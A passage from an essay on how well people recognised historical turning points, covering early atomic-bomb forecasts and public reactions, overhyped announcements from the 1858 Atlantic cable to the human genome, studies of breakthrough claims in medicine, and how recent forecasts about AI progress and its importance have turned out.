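Seven scientists in Chicago, including Szilard, wrote the most detailed forecast. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), dated 11 June, urged the government to show the bomb to representatives of other nations in a desert or on a barren island before considering its use on Japan. The scientists predicted that, without an effective international agreement, an arms race would begin in earnest by the morning after the United States first showed that it had the weapon, however it did so. They argued that a monopoly could not last because scientists everywhere knew the basic facts and a country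 as large as the Soviet Union very likely had uranium. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) called the report a prescient warning that the government had ignored.

The insiders' figures were less accurate than their general conclusions:

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Einstein, 1939: a bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft | A bomber carried the Hiroshima bomb, which weighed about 4.4 tonnes |
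| Frisch and Peierls, 1940: a bomb needs about a pound of uranium-235 | The Hiroshima bomb held about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium |
| Frisch and Peierls, 1940: it would equal 1,000 tons of dynamite | It equalled about 15,000 tons of TNT |
| Franck and colleagues, June 1945: bombs equal to 20,000 tons of TNT in ten years | The first test reached about that size five weeks later |
| Franck and colleagues, June 1945: other nations could overcome the American lead in three or four years | The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima |

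Frisch and Peierls underestimated the uranium needed for a bomb by a factor of more than 100, though they acknowledged that the critical size was their one real uncertainty. The error made a bomb look much easier to build than it was, which helped revive British and American interest. If their estimate had been accurate, fewer people in 1940 might have taken seriously their correct conclusion that a bomb was possible.

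The Chicago scientists worked on the project, yet they expected bombs to take ten years to reach a power that the first test achieved the next month. They probably did not know the details of the design work at Los Alamos, because the project restricted the sharing of information between its laboratories.

### How secrecy kept the public from judging

Szilard tried to stop the publication of fission research in 1939, but failed when Joliot-Curie's team published its results. By mid-1940 American physicists were withholding their papers, and in June 1943 the government asked editors not to mention atomic energy. The magazine *Astounding Science Fiction* inadvertently went against this request in March 1944, when it printed a story by Cleve Cartmill about a uranium-235 bomb. Counter-intelligence agents investigated and found that the story could have been based on public sources from before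 the request.

Frisch and Peierls had given a strong reason for secrecy. Perhaps nobody in Germany had yet realized that separating uranium made a bomb possible, and even a rumour might set a scientist there thinking. But secrecy also kept out people who might have considered the consequences for the rest of the world. Franck and colleagues wrote that for five years they had been part of a small group aware of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware".

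Bohr wanted the Allies to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb project in general terms before the bomb was ready. In *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), Roosevelt and Churchill rejected the suggestion that the world should be informed and ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities.

Ordinary people between 1940 and 1945 were in no position to comment on the change they were living through, so their silence, like that of the first farmers, is therefore not a failure of recognition. A historian measuring how many people recognized the nuclear age should count those who could read about fission in 1939 and those who heard the news in August 1945, and leave out most people in between.

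Secrecy continued after the war. The government published a long technical account of the project six days after Hiroshima, but not the number of bombs it had. By later official figures, the United States had only 9 in 1946 and 13 in 1947, which people debating whether an atomic war was about to begin had no way of knowing.

### The first reactions

In his statement of 6 August, Truman described the bomb as "a harnessing of the basic power of the universe" and said that atomic energy "ushers in a new era in man's understanding of nature's forces". Presidents have a motive to exaggerate their achievements, so the reactions of people outside the government are more informative. That evening the radio commentator H. V. Kaltenborn said, "For all we know, we have created a Frankenstein!", and warned that others could turn the weapon against America. The next day Hanson Baldwin, the military editor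 of the *New York Times*, wrote that a new chapter in human history had opened.

Norman Cousins, the editor of the *Saturday Review*, published an essay called "Modern Man Is Obsolete" on 18 August. He argued that Hiroshima had violently ended one stage of history and begun another, and that nations could survive only by giving up their sovereignty to a world government. Later that year Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, said that it had "altered abruptly and profoundly the nature of the world".

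In all these cases, people ranked the event's importance within days or months. In *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985), the historian Paul Boyer examined editorials, sermons, cartoons, songs and letters, and found that Americans had taken up nearly all the main themes of later nuclear debate almost immediately. His material covers far more kinds of people than the ministers and poets who commented on cotton. Later judges have agreed with the first reactions. In 1999, American journalists and scholars surveyed by the Newseum, a museum of journalism, chose Hiroshima as the top news story of the twentieth century.

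In "You and the Atom Bomb", published in *Tribune* on 19 October 1945, George Orwell remarked that the bomb had aroused less discussion than one might expect, considering how likely it was to blow everyone to pieces within five years. He was complaining specifically that there was too little discussion of the question he thought mattered most, whether bombs would be cheap or expensive to make.

### What Americans told pollsters

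Polls give a better idea of ordinary opinion than editorials do, and Hiroshima is the first case considered here for which they exist. The second row below comes from a survey by Elmo Roper for *Fortune* magazine, and the others from Gallup:

| Date | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| August 1945 | Do you approve or disapprove of using the new atomic bomb on Japanese cities? | Approve 85%, disapprove 10% |
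| Late 1945 | Which of these comes closest to describing how you feel about our use of the atomic bomb? | Used the two bombs as we did 54%; quickly used many more before Japan could surrender 23%; first dropped one on an unpopulated area 14%; used none 5% |
| September 1945 | Do you think it was a good thing or a bad thing that the atomic bomb was developed? | Good 69%, bad 17% |
| October 1947 | The same question | Good 55%, bad 38% |
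| 1946 | Should the United Nations become a world government with power to control the armed forces of all nations, including the United States? | Yes 54%, no 24% |

None of these questions asked how important the bomb was, so we cannot tell from the polls how many people considered it a turning point. The answers on world government come closest, since a majority told pollsters they were willing to put American forces under an international authority. That is a large concession, though people also had two world wars in mind.

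The August poll counts against one of the Chicago scientists' forecasts. They had doubted that Americans would support using such an indiscriminate weapon if they understood its effects, and they pointed to public opposition to poison gas. In the poll, people who wished the country had dropped many more bombs outnumbered those who wished it had begun with a demonstration or dropped none. The poll was an imperfect test of the forecast, because respondents knew very little about radiation and had just learned that the war was ending.

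By October 1947 the share of Americans who thought the bomb was a bad development had more than doubled, although nobody had used another in war. In the meantime, Americans had read John Hersey's account of the survivors of Hiroshima, which filled an issue of the *New Yorker* in August 1946, and relations with the Soviet Union had become much worse.

### De Seversky and Blackett

Some people thought the first reactions were exaggerated. Alexander de Seversky, an aircraft designer who had promoted strategic bombing during the war, visited both ruined cities and published "Atomic Bomb Hysteria" in *Reader's Digest* in February 1946. He argued that Hiroshima had burned because it was built of wood, and that about 200 bombers carrying incendiaries could have done the same damage. He claimed the bomb would have done no more harm to New York or Chicago than a ten-ton conventional bomb.

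De Seversky was right about the 200 bombers; the United States Strategic Bombing Survey put the figure at 220. He was also right that many concrete buildings had survived, and that the fire raid on Tokyo in March 1945 had killed people on a similar scale. But his comparison with a ten-ton bomb was absurd. He also underrated the importance of needing one aircraft instead of 220, because a country with 220 aircraft and enough atomic bombs could now attack 220 cities.

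In *Military and Political Consequences of Atomic Energy* (1948), the British physicist P. M. S. Blackett argued that atomic bombs of the existing kind, in the numbers likely to be available for some years, would not by themselves defeat a country as large as the Soviet Union. He pointed out that Germany had gone on fighting under more than a million tons of ordinary bombs. Szilard recalled that when he tried to interest Blackett in a chain reaction in the 1930s, Blackett told him he would have no luck with "such fantastic ideas" in England.

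Many reviewers in Britain and America attacked Blackett's book, partly because he also described Hiroshima as the first major operation of the cold diplomatic war with Russia. But secret American studies supported him on the military question. A committee under General Hubert Harmon concluded in May 1949 that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. Blackett had reached much the same conclusion without access to the plans.

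His argument depended on bombs being few and small, and it soon went out of date. The United States had hundreds of bombs by 1950, and in November 1952 it tested a hydrogen device about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. De Seversky and Blackett described the weapons of 1945 more accurately than most alarmed commentators did, but the commentators were more accurate about how the weapons would develop.

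### How the early forecasts turned out

People who agreed that the bomb had changed the world expected it to change in very different ways:

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war within about five years (Orwell, 1945) | No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki |
| World government or destruction (Cousins, 1945) | Neither |
| A car will run for a year on a pellet the size of a vitamin pill (the science writer David Dietz, 1945) | Nobody built one |
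| The Soviet Union will need about twenty years to make a bomb (General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, 1945) | It needed four |
| A long "peace that is no peace" between a few great powers (Orwell, 1945) | The Cold War lasted more than forty years |
| The main purpose of armed forces will be to prevent wars, not win them (the strategist Bernard Brodie, 1946) | Deterrence became the basis of nuclear policy |

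Fear of a nuclear war could have been reasonable even though none happened. Someone who gave it a 30% chance could have been right, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 came close enough to war to suggest that the chance was real. Orwell's "within the next five years" is easier to fault, because only the United States had atomic bombs for most of that time.

Cousins and many scientists warned that nations would have to choose between giving up their independence and fighting an atomic war. *One World or None*, a collection of essays that sold widely in 1946, put the choice in its title. They were right that nations would find the weapon very hard to control, and Bohr reported in 1950 that negotiations in the United Nations had produced no agreement. They did not expect that rival states could go on threatening each other for decades while avoiding both outcomes.

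Brodie expected this, or something close to it. In *The Absolute Weapon* (1946) he reasoned that no defence could stop every bomb, so an attacker would have to expect ruin in return. An attacker that could not destroy the other side's ability to strike back had nothing to gain. Having more bombs than the enemy would matter little once both sides had enough. The American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* notes that Frisch and Peierls had made the central point in 1940, anticipating the Cold War.

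It is harder to say how much deterrence contributed to the peace. The political scientist John Mueller argued in 1988 that the great powers would have avoided another world war even without nuclear weapons, since they remembered the last one and were broadly content with the result. If he is right, Brodie correctly predicted what governments would believe and plan for, but the peace had other causes. No one can rerun history without the bomb, so this part of Brodie's forecast may never be firmly confirmed or refuted.

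The most popular forecast, cheap atomic power for everything, was the least accurate. In his own statement, Truman said cautiously that atomic energy might one day supplement coal, oil and falling water but could not yet compete with them commercially. But in the 1950s Lewis Strauss, the banker Szilard had written to in 1939, headed the Atomic Energy Commission and liked to say that nuclear electricity would be too cheap to meter. Szilard had doubted in 1939 that nuclear power would be worth its cost. Nuclear plants supplied about a sixth of the world's electricity at their peak in the 1990s and supply about a tenth now. The industry is substantial, but it has not brought the new world that people had been promised since the first excitement about radium.

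### What a public demonstration supplies

A reader of the *New York Times* in 1939 had most of the information needed to rank fission among the great discoveries. But in 1932 the same reader had seen an announcement that splitting the atom would transform civilization, and in 1933 a report that the idea was moonshine. Newspapers reported wonderful or terrible discoveries whether or not anything came of them, so each new story was weak evidence. The destruction of Hiroshima was much stronger evidence, because only a working atomic bomb could have allowed one aircraft to destroy some five square miles of a city with one explosion.

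The explosion also made the change visible without measurement. A farmer would have had to count thousands of ears of barley to detect a generation's progress, and Dittmar needed population figures for hundreds of cities to find the effect of printing on their growth. The change at Hiroshima was sudden and its cause was not in doubt, and anyone could see it by comparing photographs from before and after.

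Everyone also learns of a public event at once and knows that others have heard. Macaulay expected people to call him insane if he predicted the England of 1930, but a writer who announced a new age in August 1945 risked only being unoriginal. Some people may have joined in because the risk was so low, which makes a thousand similar editorials weaker evidence than a thousand independent judgments would be.

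The demonstration helped people much less to foresee what would follow. It proved that an atom bomb worked, which is why Franck and colleagues worried that even a harmless test would show other countries that the effort was worth making. It could not show whether governments would use the weapon again or what electricity from a reactor would cost. The size of the explosion probably encouraged people to think that the energy would be nearly free.

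Without the bomb, people might have been slow to notice that the nuclear age had begun. A historian could reasonably date its start to 2 December 1942, when Fermi's team started the first controlled chain reaction in Chicago. Only a few dozen people were present, and they had to keep it secret.

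## Announced turning points that fell short

People sometimes celebrate a dramatic public success as the start of a new age when it is not. Lists of great turning points leave out such cases, along with smaller false alarms, such as the many cables whose importance American diplomats overrated and the promised car that would run on an atomic pellet. Five well-documented announcements made between 1858 and 2000 show how such claims go wrong, but not how often, because people remember these five largely for falling short.

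### The Atlantic telegraph

On 5 August 1858 ships landed the two ends of a telegraph cable in Ireland and Newfoundland. Until then, news had crossed the ocean by steamship in about ten days. The next morning the London *Times* wrote that nothing since the discovery of Columbus was "in any degree comparable" to this enlargement of human activity. Henry Field, whose brother Cyrus had led the project, collected this and other reactions in *The Story of the Atlantic Telegraph*. American admirers ranked the cable close to the invention of printing, and New York lit so many lamps that the cupola of City Hall caught fire. On 16 August President Buchanan told Queen Victoria that he hoped the cable would prove "a bond of perpetual peace and friendship between the kindred nations". Preachers went further and asked whether it marked the start of an age without war.

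Signals on the 1858 Atlantic cable were weak from the start, and Queen Victoria's message of about a hundred words took some sixteen hours to send. The cable failed the same week New York held a procession for Cyrus Field. No lasting cable crossed the Atlantic until 1866. By then the United States had fought a civil war between states already connected by telegraph.

Buchanan's words held up better than the preachers' did. He was expressing a hope, and Britain and the United States have stayed at peace, though they had already been at peace since 1815 and came close to war in 1861. He also asked the Christian nations to agree that the cable should remain neutral "even in the midst of hostilities", so he evidently expected further wars. Nobody honoured the idea of neutral cables for long, and on 5 August 1914, 56 years to the day after the landing, a British ship cut Germany's undersea cables.

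The *Times* was eight years early about the cable, but it had good reason to call telegraphy important, since traders in New York could eventually learn London prices the same day. The people who expected peace were wrong. According to American Heritage's *1858 One Hundred And Twenty-five Years Ago* (1983), Henry David Thoreau had doubted in 1854 that people on the two sides of the ocean would have much to tell each other, but he was wrong too, and the cable companies never lacked customers.

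### Hoover and the end of poverty

In the 1920s many American businessmen and economists believed they were living in a "new era" of growth without serious slumps. Herbert Hoover famously expressed this belief when he accepted the Republican nomination for president in August 1928. National Archives' *Kicking off a Presidential Campaign* quotes him as saying that no country had ever come as close as America to "the final triumph over poverty". He said that if the country had a chance to continue the policies of the last eight years, it would soon be in sight of the day when poverty would disappear. He made a similar claim in an October speech, reprinted in Teaching American History's *Rugged Individualism*, and then won 40 of the 48 states.

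In October 1929, the economist Irving Fisher said that share prices had reached what looked like a permanently high plateau. They crashed within two weeks and did not recover fully until 1954. By 1933 the economy was producing about a quarter less than in 1929, and about a quarter of workers had no job.

Hoover's comparison with the past was probably true, since few people anywhere had ever been as rich as Americans were in 1928. The long-term optimists were also right about growth, because output per person in the United States is now about seven times its 1929 level. Hoover defined poverty narrowly, as hunger, cold, ignorance and fear of old age among people willing to work. Much of that later declined, partly because of the public pensions his successor introduced.

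Herbert Hoover predicted in 1928 that poverty would soon vanish and that existing policies would be enough. His party kept the presidency until 1933, so he could not blame voters for denying him the chance to continue those policies. His best defence comes from Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz, who argued in 1963 that the Federal Reserve had turned an ordinary recession into a disaster by letting the money supply shrink by a third. If they were right, nothing in the economy of 1928 made the Depression inevitable. But his forecast still had to allow for bad decisions by central bankers.

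### The Space Age

The Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957. The next year, the philosopher Hannah Arendt opened a book by calling the launch an event "second in importance to no other, not even to the splitting of the atom". President Nixon went further when he greeted the crew of Apollo 11, who had just made the first crewed landing on the Moon. NASA's *President Nixon* (2018) places the meeting aboard the recovery ship *Hornet* on 24 July 1969. The transcript in History in Pieces' *President Nixon Greets Apollo 11 Astronauts* shows that he called this "the greatest week in the history of the world since the Creation", because the world was now "bigger, infinitely".

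When Nixon greeted the three Apollo 11 astronauts on their return in July 1969, he called it the greatest week since the Creation, but he did not fund space travel accordingly. That September, a group led by his vice president proposed sending people to Mars in the 1980s. Nixon approved only a space shuttle, which could not leave Earth's orbit. Twelve men had walked on the Moon by December 1972, and nobody has since. NASA's share of federal spending peaked at more than 4% in 1966 and fell below 1% by 1975. Nixon's budgets are better evidence of how important he thought space travel was than his greeting to the astronauts.

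Satellites support the idea of a Space Age. More than 10,000 of them now help people forecast the weather, find their way and make calls, which is a lasting change in ordinary life. But this change came from machines orbiting the Earth, whereas Arendt and Nixon were excited about people leaving it. They were right that something important had begun, but so far they have been wrong about what it would lead to. Nixon gave no date, so if people settle on other planets in 2200, historians may decide that he was only early.

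### The end of history

In February 1989, nine months before the Berlin Wall fell, the American political scientist Francis Fukuyama suggested in *Have We Reached the End of History?* (1989) that the world might be witnessing "the end point of mankind's ideological evolution". He took the idea from the philosopher Hegel. He meant that no other system could still claim to be better in principle than liberal democracy, even though events would continue and many countries would not adopt it for a long time. A magazine published the essay that summer as "The End of History?", and Quillette's *Last Man Standing* (2026) remarks that he has been answering for that title for 37 years.

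His particular forecasts were more cautious than his title, and several were good:

| Forecast of February 1989 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Marxism-Leninism will die as an ideology of world importance | Communist rule collapsed in eastern Europe that year and in the Soviet Union in 1991, though China's ruling party still professes it |
| Russia and China are unlikely to become liberal societies in the foreseeable future | Neither has |
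| Pressure for political change in China will inevitably grow | Huge protests began in April 1989 and the army crushed them in June; the system has not opened since |
| Ethnic and nationalist violence will stay high and may rise | Yugoslavia broke up in a series of wars, and Rwanda suffered a genocide |
| Large-scale conflict between states appears to be passing from the scene | Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 |

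Even on the last of these, he had warned that extreme nationalists in the Soviet Union believed passionately in their cause and that the fascist alternative was perhaps not finished there.

Democracy spread for more than a decade, as one would expect if he were right, and then retreated. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, use expert ratings of how democratic each country is, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average country's score peaked in 2012 and is now back at its 1995 level. When countries are weighted by population, the average peaked in 2003 and is now back at its 1978 level. They also estimate that 74% of people live in autocracies, up from 50% in 2005. That figure depends heavily on India, which they class as an autocracy. Counting India as a democracy would lower it to about 56%. Our World in Data points out that the size of the decline varies with the measure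 and argues that the world is still much more democratic than it was half a century ago.

These numbers describe how countries are governed, but Fukuyama's main claim was about ideas. The New Republic's *Francis Fukuyama Was Right About Liberal Democracy* argues on those grounds that history has largely proved him correct and that many critics have misunderstood him. Fukuyama himself concedes more in *The Eras of Francis Fukuyama*, a 2026 discussion of the essay with another political scientist, Mounk. He said that China had disproved an argument from his later book, that people who grow richer and better educated will demand democracy. He also said that the real counterargument would be that liberal democracy has serious contradictions of its own. Mounk thinks it does, though he agrees that no rival ideology has emerged with the same general appeal.

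Fukuyama was right about communism and too hopeful about China. His central claim is still undecided, as he acknowledges. He would concede he was wrong if, in a generation or fifty years, China led the world and the United States had decayed into anarchy. A claim about where history will end up is hard to refute at any particular date. The philosopher Alexandre Kojève, whose reading of Hegel Fukuyama drew on, held that history had ended at the Battle of Jena in 1806, and he still held this view after two world wars.

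### The human genome

On 26 June 2000 President Clinton announced that scientists had completed a first survey of the roughly three billion letters of human DNA, which he called "the most important, most wondrous map ever produced by humankind" (Clinton 2000, *Remarks on the Completion of the First Survey of the Human Genome*). The survey was still full of gaps, and the Associated Press (2000) called it a first rough map. The Scientist's *The Human Genome* describes it as two products, a working draft by a public project and a first assembly by a private company, Celera.

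Clinton's predictions have had mixed results. He promised a virtually error-free version of the genome within three years, and researchers announced one in April 2003, though others did not fill the last gaps until 2022. He said that genome science would transform the treatment of "most, if not all, human diseases", and that in coming years doctors would increasingly be able to cure Alzheimer's, Parkinson's, diabetes and cancer by attacking their genetic roots. After 26 years, doctors still cannot cure Alzheimer's or Parkinson's. More tentatively, he thought it conceivable that "our children's children" would know cancer only as a constellation of stars. Most of those grandchildren are not yet adults, so it is too early to judge that prediction.

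Clinton had some evidence. He mentioned new drugs that precisely targeted the faulty genes in some leukemias and breast cancers. One of them, imatinib, soon turned a deadly leukemia into a disease that people can live with for decades. But scientists had found the genetic fault behind that leukemia long before anyone mapped the genome, so the drug's success was not evidence of what the map would add. The map's own benefits came more slowly. Reading one person's genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and now costs less than $1,000, which lets doctors diagnose many rare diseases and choose drugs for some tumours. Common diseases proved much harder, because most involve hundreds of genes with small effects, as well as diet, age and chance.

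Clinton's claim was therefore too early rather than baseless. He also called the achievement "only a starting point", a qualification that few people quote.

### Why people announce turning points

Several of these speakers had something to gain from their claims. Hoover was asking for votes, and he made the end of poverty depend on keeping his party's policies. Clinton called for "sustained and vigorous support" for research in the same speech and promised to help biotechnology companies make long-term investments. The Associated Press reported that he had also helped to calm a bitter rivalry between the public and private teams. A joint ceremony let both teams share the credit, which helps to explain why they celebrated before either had finished. Nixon was about to tour the world, and he told the astronauts that he expected to find the effects of their success along the way.

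Two attempts to lay the Atlantic cable had already failed, and most people had given up on it by the time it succeeded in August 1858. Henry Field thought this made the excitement greater, and that people would have been prepared for success in June. The cable would have been just as useful in June, so some of the enthusiasm came from surprise. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1973 that people judge things partly by how easily they come to mind, and recent news comes to mind easily. Years later, Field found it strange to read that month's newspapers "in cold blood".

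Readers can also exaggerate a claim, and some who are attracted by a bold title don't read much further. Most people forgot the question mark in Fukuyama's title, much as they forgot Rutherford's qualification about "present knowledge" when they repeated his remark on moonshine.

Having a motive to announce a turning point does not make the announcement false. The Mainz printers who praised printing in their colophons were advertising their own books, and Truman had strong political reasons to present the atomic bomb as the start of a new era, but they were right.

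A motive to announce a turning point makes the announcement less informative. Suppose, using invented figures, that a president would call a scientific success epoch-making in 90% of cases when it was and in 60% of cases when it was not. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, so the announcement should raise a listener's odds that the success was epoch-making by only half. The president's motive is not a reason to lower those odds. If a speaker would have said the same thing in any case, the listener should ignore the speech and look at the cable, the economy or the genome.

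### The missing count

Nobody knows what share of announced turning points prove real, because nobody has collected all the announcements.

A fair count would need researchers to settle four things before they looked at any outcomes:

- **A fixed body of text.** They might take every issue of one newspaper, or the official *Public Papers of the Presidents*, which contains Clinton's remarks on the genome along with thousands of duller ones.
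- **Fixed wording.** They would collect every passage with phrases such as "turning point" or "new era", including those about bridges and tax bills.
- **A fixed waiting time.** Each claim would get the same number of years to come true.
- **A fixed test of success.** Ideally, the judges would not know how confidently anyone had made the claim.

Medical researchers have come closest to doing this, though for claims much smaller than the start of a new age. *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis, 2003) examined 101 papers from six leading journals that clearly promised a new way to treat or prevent disease. *How often do highly promising cancer biology discoveries translate into effective treatments?* (Waters and Prasad, 2021) used a medical database to find early-stage cancer papers containing the words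 "breakthrough", "landmark", "groundbreaking" or "highly promising". The search found 88 papers making 70 distinct claims.

| | Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues | Waters and Prasad |
|---|---|---|
| Years of the claims | 1979–1983 | 1999–2009 |
| Date of the check | October 2002 | June 2020 |
| Number of claims | 101 | 70 |
| Reached doctors | 5 licensed (5%) | 12 adopted (17%) |
| Passed a stricter test | 1 in extensive use (1%) | 5 shown to lengthen life (7%) |

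The share of promises that were fulfilled depends on the test. In the older group, 27 of the 101 promises led to at least one published randomized trial, and 19 led to a favourable one, so the share could be 19% by a generous test or 1% by a strict one.

The result also depends on how long one waits. From the time Waters and Prasad list for each successful therapy, one can calculate that 9 of the 88 papers (10%) had come true after five years, 14 (16%) after ten and 17 (19%) by the end of the study. Waiting longer adds fewer successes, however. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues found that a technology not tested in humans within 10 to 12 years was unlikely to be tested later. Ioannidis (2006), in *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings*, describes fields in which exaggerated claims and extreme contradictions follow each other rapidly, so the result of a very early check may depend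 on which came last.

The cancer figure probably makes the predictions look somewhat better than they were. Five of the 17 successful papers appeared less than a year before regulators approved the treatment, when predicting success took little foresight. The researchers also accepted some loose matches. One paper had promised immunotherapy for mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, and they counted that promise as fulfilled by bevacizumab, a drug that works mainly by restricting a tumour's blood supply.

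In their data, claims came true in 5 of the 11 papers that reported industry funding, compared with 6 of the 59 that did not. Companies have a reason to exaggerate, but they also have a reason to pick good prospects and the money to push them through trials. A reader who dismissed every industry-funded claim would have dismissed the more successful group. The numbers are small, but the older study likewise found that industry involvement was the strongest predictor of whether anyone tested a discovery in patients.

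Neither team collected ordinary papers for comparison, so their results give the precision of breakthrough claims but not the likelihood ratio. Papers with such claims may do no better than papers without them.

Claims about whole epochs would be harder to count. A single event can produce thousands of editorials that repeat one another, so researchers would have to decide which of them are separate claims. Few announcers say what would prove them wrong. Researchers would also have to wait much longer than for a drug before judging a claim. With a fifty-year wait, researchers in 2026 could judge claims by Buchanan, Hoover and Nixon, but not yet those by Fukuyama or Clinton. The length of the wait can change the result even for a simple claim, such as the one in August 1858 that a telegraph cable now joined Europe and America, which would have counted as a failure after five years but a success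 after ten.

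## What the record implies for judgments about AI

Company leaders, economists and politicians now often compare artificial intelligence (AI) with the industrial revolution. Later historians will decide whether they were right, but it is already possible to check what each group claims, how accurate recent forecasts have been and whether the arguments people draw from history are sound.

### Who calls AI a turning point

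The strongest statements come from people who run AI companies. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he wrote that he and others had long suspected AI would be one of the rare technologies that change all of politics, as nuclear weapons and the industrial revolution had. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he described humanity as entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable".

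Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in June 2026 that AI would have ten times the impact of the industrial revolution and arrive ten times as fast. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. According to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese news report, in June he expected AGI in three to five years, and by October he expected it in two to three. In those four months, the midpoint of his forecast moved about 14 months earlier, from mid-2030 to spring 2029.

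Economists are more guarded. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced a statement signed in July 2026 by more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates. As quoted in ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026), the statement says that AI "may" become radically more powerful within ten years, and that this "could" transform the economy more than the industrial revolution did, in far less time. The signatories are claiming that this is possible, so they will not be wrong if it fails to happen. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'We are driving in the fog'*, reported that economists admitted they had little information to guide them.

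The list of names is still long and varied. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported almost 2,000 names within days, from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson on the right. The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare* also lists Daron Acemoglu, who had estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by less than 1% over ten years.

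Some governments have made bolder claims than the economists. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 promised "an industrial revolution, an information revolution, and a renaissance—all at once".

Financial markets are harder to interpret. In October 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion, so investors clearly expected AI to make a lot of money, but a product can be very profitable without changing the course of human life. Interest rates may be a better test. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that people who expected AI to make them much richer soon, or to kill them, would have less reason to save, so long-term rates would rise. They concluded from rates at the time that investors expected neither.

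Surveys suggest that most people have at least noticed AI. In a 2024 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, about two thirds of respondents expected it to change their daily lives profoundly within three to five years. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center found that 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, while 10% were more excited than concerned. Neither Ipsos nor Pew asked people to rank AI against other changes, so we can't tell how many would call it a turning point.

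Some outright sceptics remain. The political scientist David Karpf (2026), in *A few notes on the state of AI right now*, accepts that AI is a real product but calls the promised AI future vaporware, meaning something that companies announce and never deliver. But FAI's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators* says that most people dismissed language models when ChatGPT appeared, and that fewer now need convincing that AI matters. The people who are convinced disagree about how much it matters and how soon its effects will come.

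### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), is the most influential case against the company leaders' view. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which they consider transformative. They use the phrase to describe present AI, predict its foreseeable future and recommend how to treat it. They reject thinking of AI as a separate species that may become superintelligent.

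Their prediction depends on separating what AI can do from what people do with it. In slides for a talk with the same title, Narayanan divides the process into stages:

1. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model.
2. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor.
3. Early users try the products on simple tasks.
4. People and organizations change how they work to take advantage of them.

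A jump in the first stage can happen in months, but the fourth stage may take decades. American factories could buy electric power from the 1880s, but they got most of the benefit only in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt them around small motors. For the same reason, Narayanan warns that tests of a model do not show whether a product is useful.

Electrification permanently changed a large part of human life, so it was a turning point, and a technology just like it would be another. People sometimes cite Narayanan and Kapoor's work as if it showed that AI is unimportant, but in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they say explicitly that normal does not mean mundane or predictable. They disagree with Amodei and Hassabis mainly about speed and about what AI will become.

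*AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that *AI as Normal Technology* moves too quickly from the claim that impacts arrive gradually to the conclusion that AI is like past technologies. That objection to the inference is fair, since farming spread slowly and was unlike anything before it. But it doesn't refute the prediction that AI's impacts will be gradual, which so far fits the lack of an effect on the economy as a whole.

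### How recent forecasts turned out

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most people had expected too little. These are some of the results:

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
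| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured in human working time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
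| AI solves an important open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | Hundreds solved by October 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, were among the slowest, along with the general public. AI experts did better. Company leaders were the main group that expected too much, though only slightly. Todd thinks a reader who took the leaders' "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

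Other records are less one-sided. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, almost exactly right. The same forecasters underestimated results on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, by 20 percentage points. The State of AI Report, an annual review run by an investor, has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Todd's own forecast for the two companies' revenue, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may also prove too high.

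Todd's results are strong evidence against the idea that AI companies' claims about the next year or two are mostly hype. They are much weaker evidence that AI is a turning point. In 1961 President Kennedy called for a Moon landing by the end of the decade, and NASA did it with five months to spare. Anyone scoring forecasts in 1969 would have found that the optimists about rockets had been right, but those optimists also expected an age of people living in space, which has not arrived.

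The forecasts in the table also went wrong partly because progress sped up after 2024, and in early 2025 forecasters could not tell whether the faster trend would last. Todd often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. Five forecasts that miss for the same reason are closer to one mistake than to five, and the next surprise could be a slowdown.

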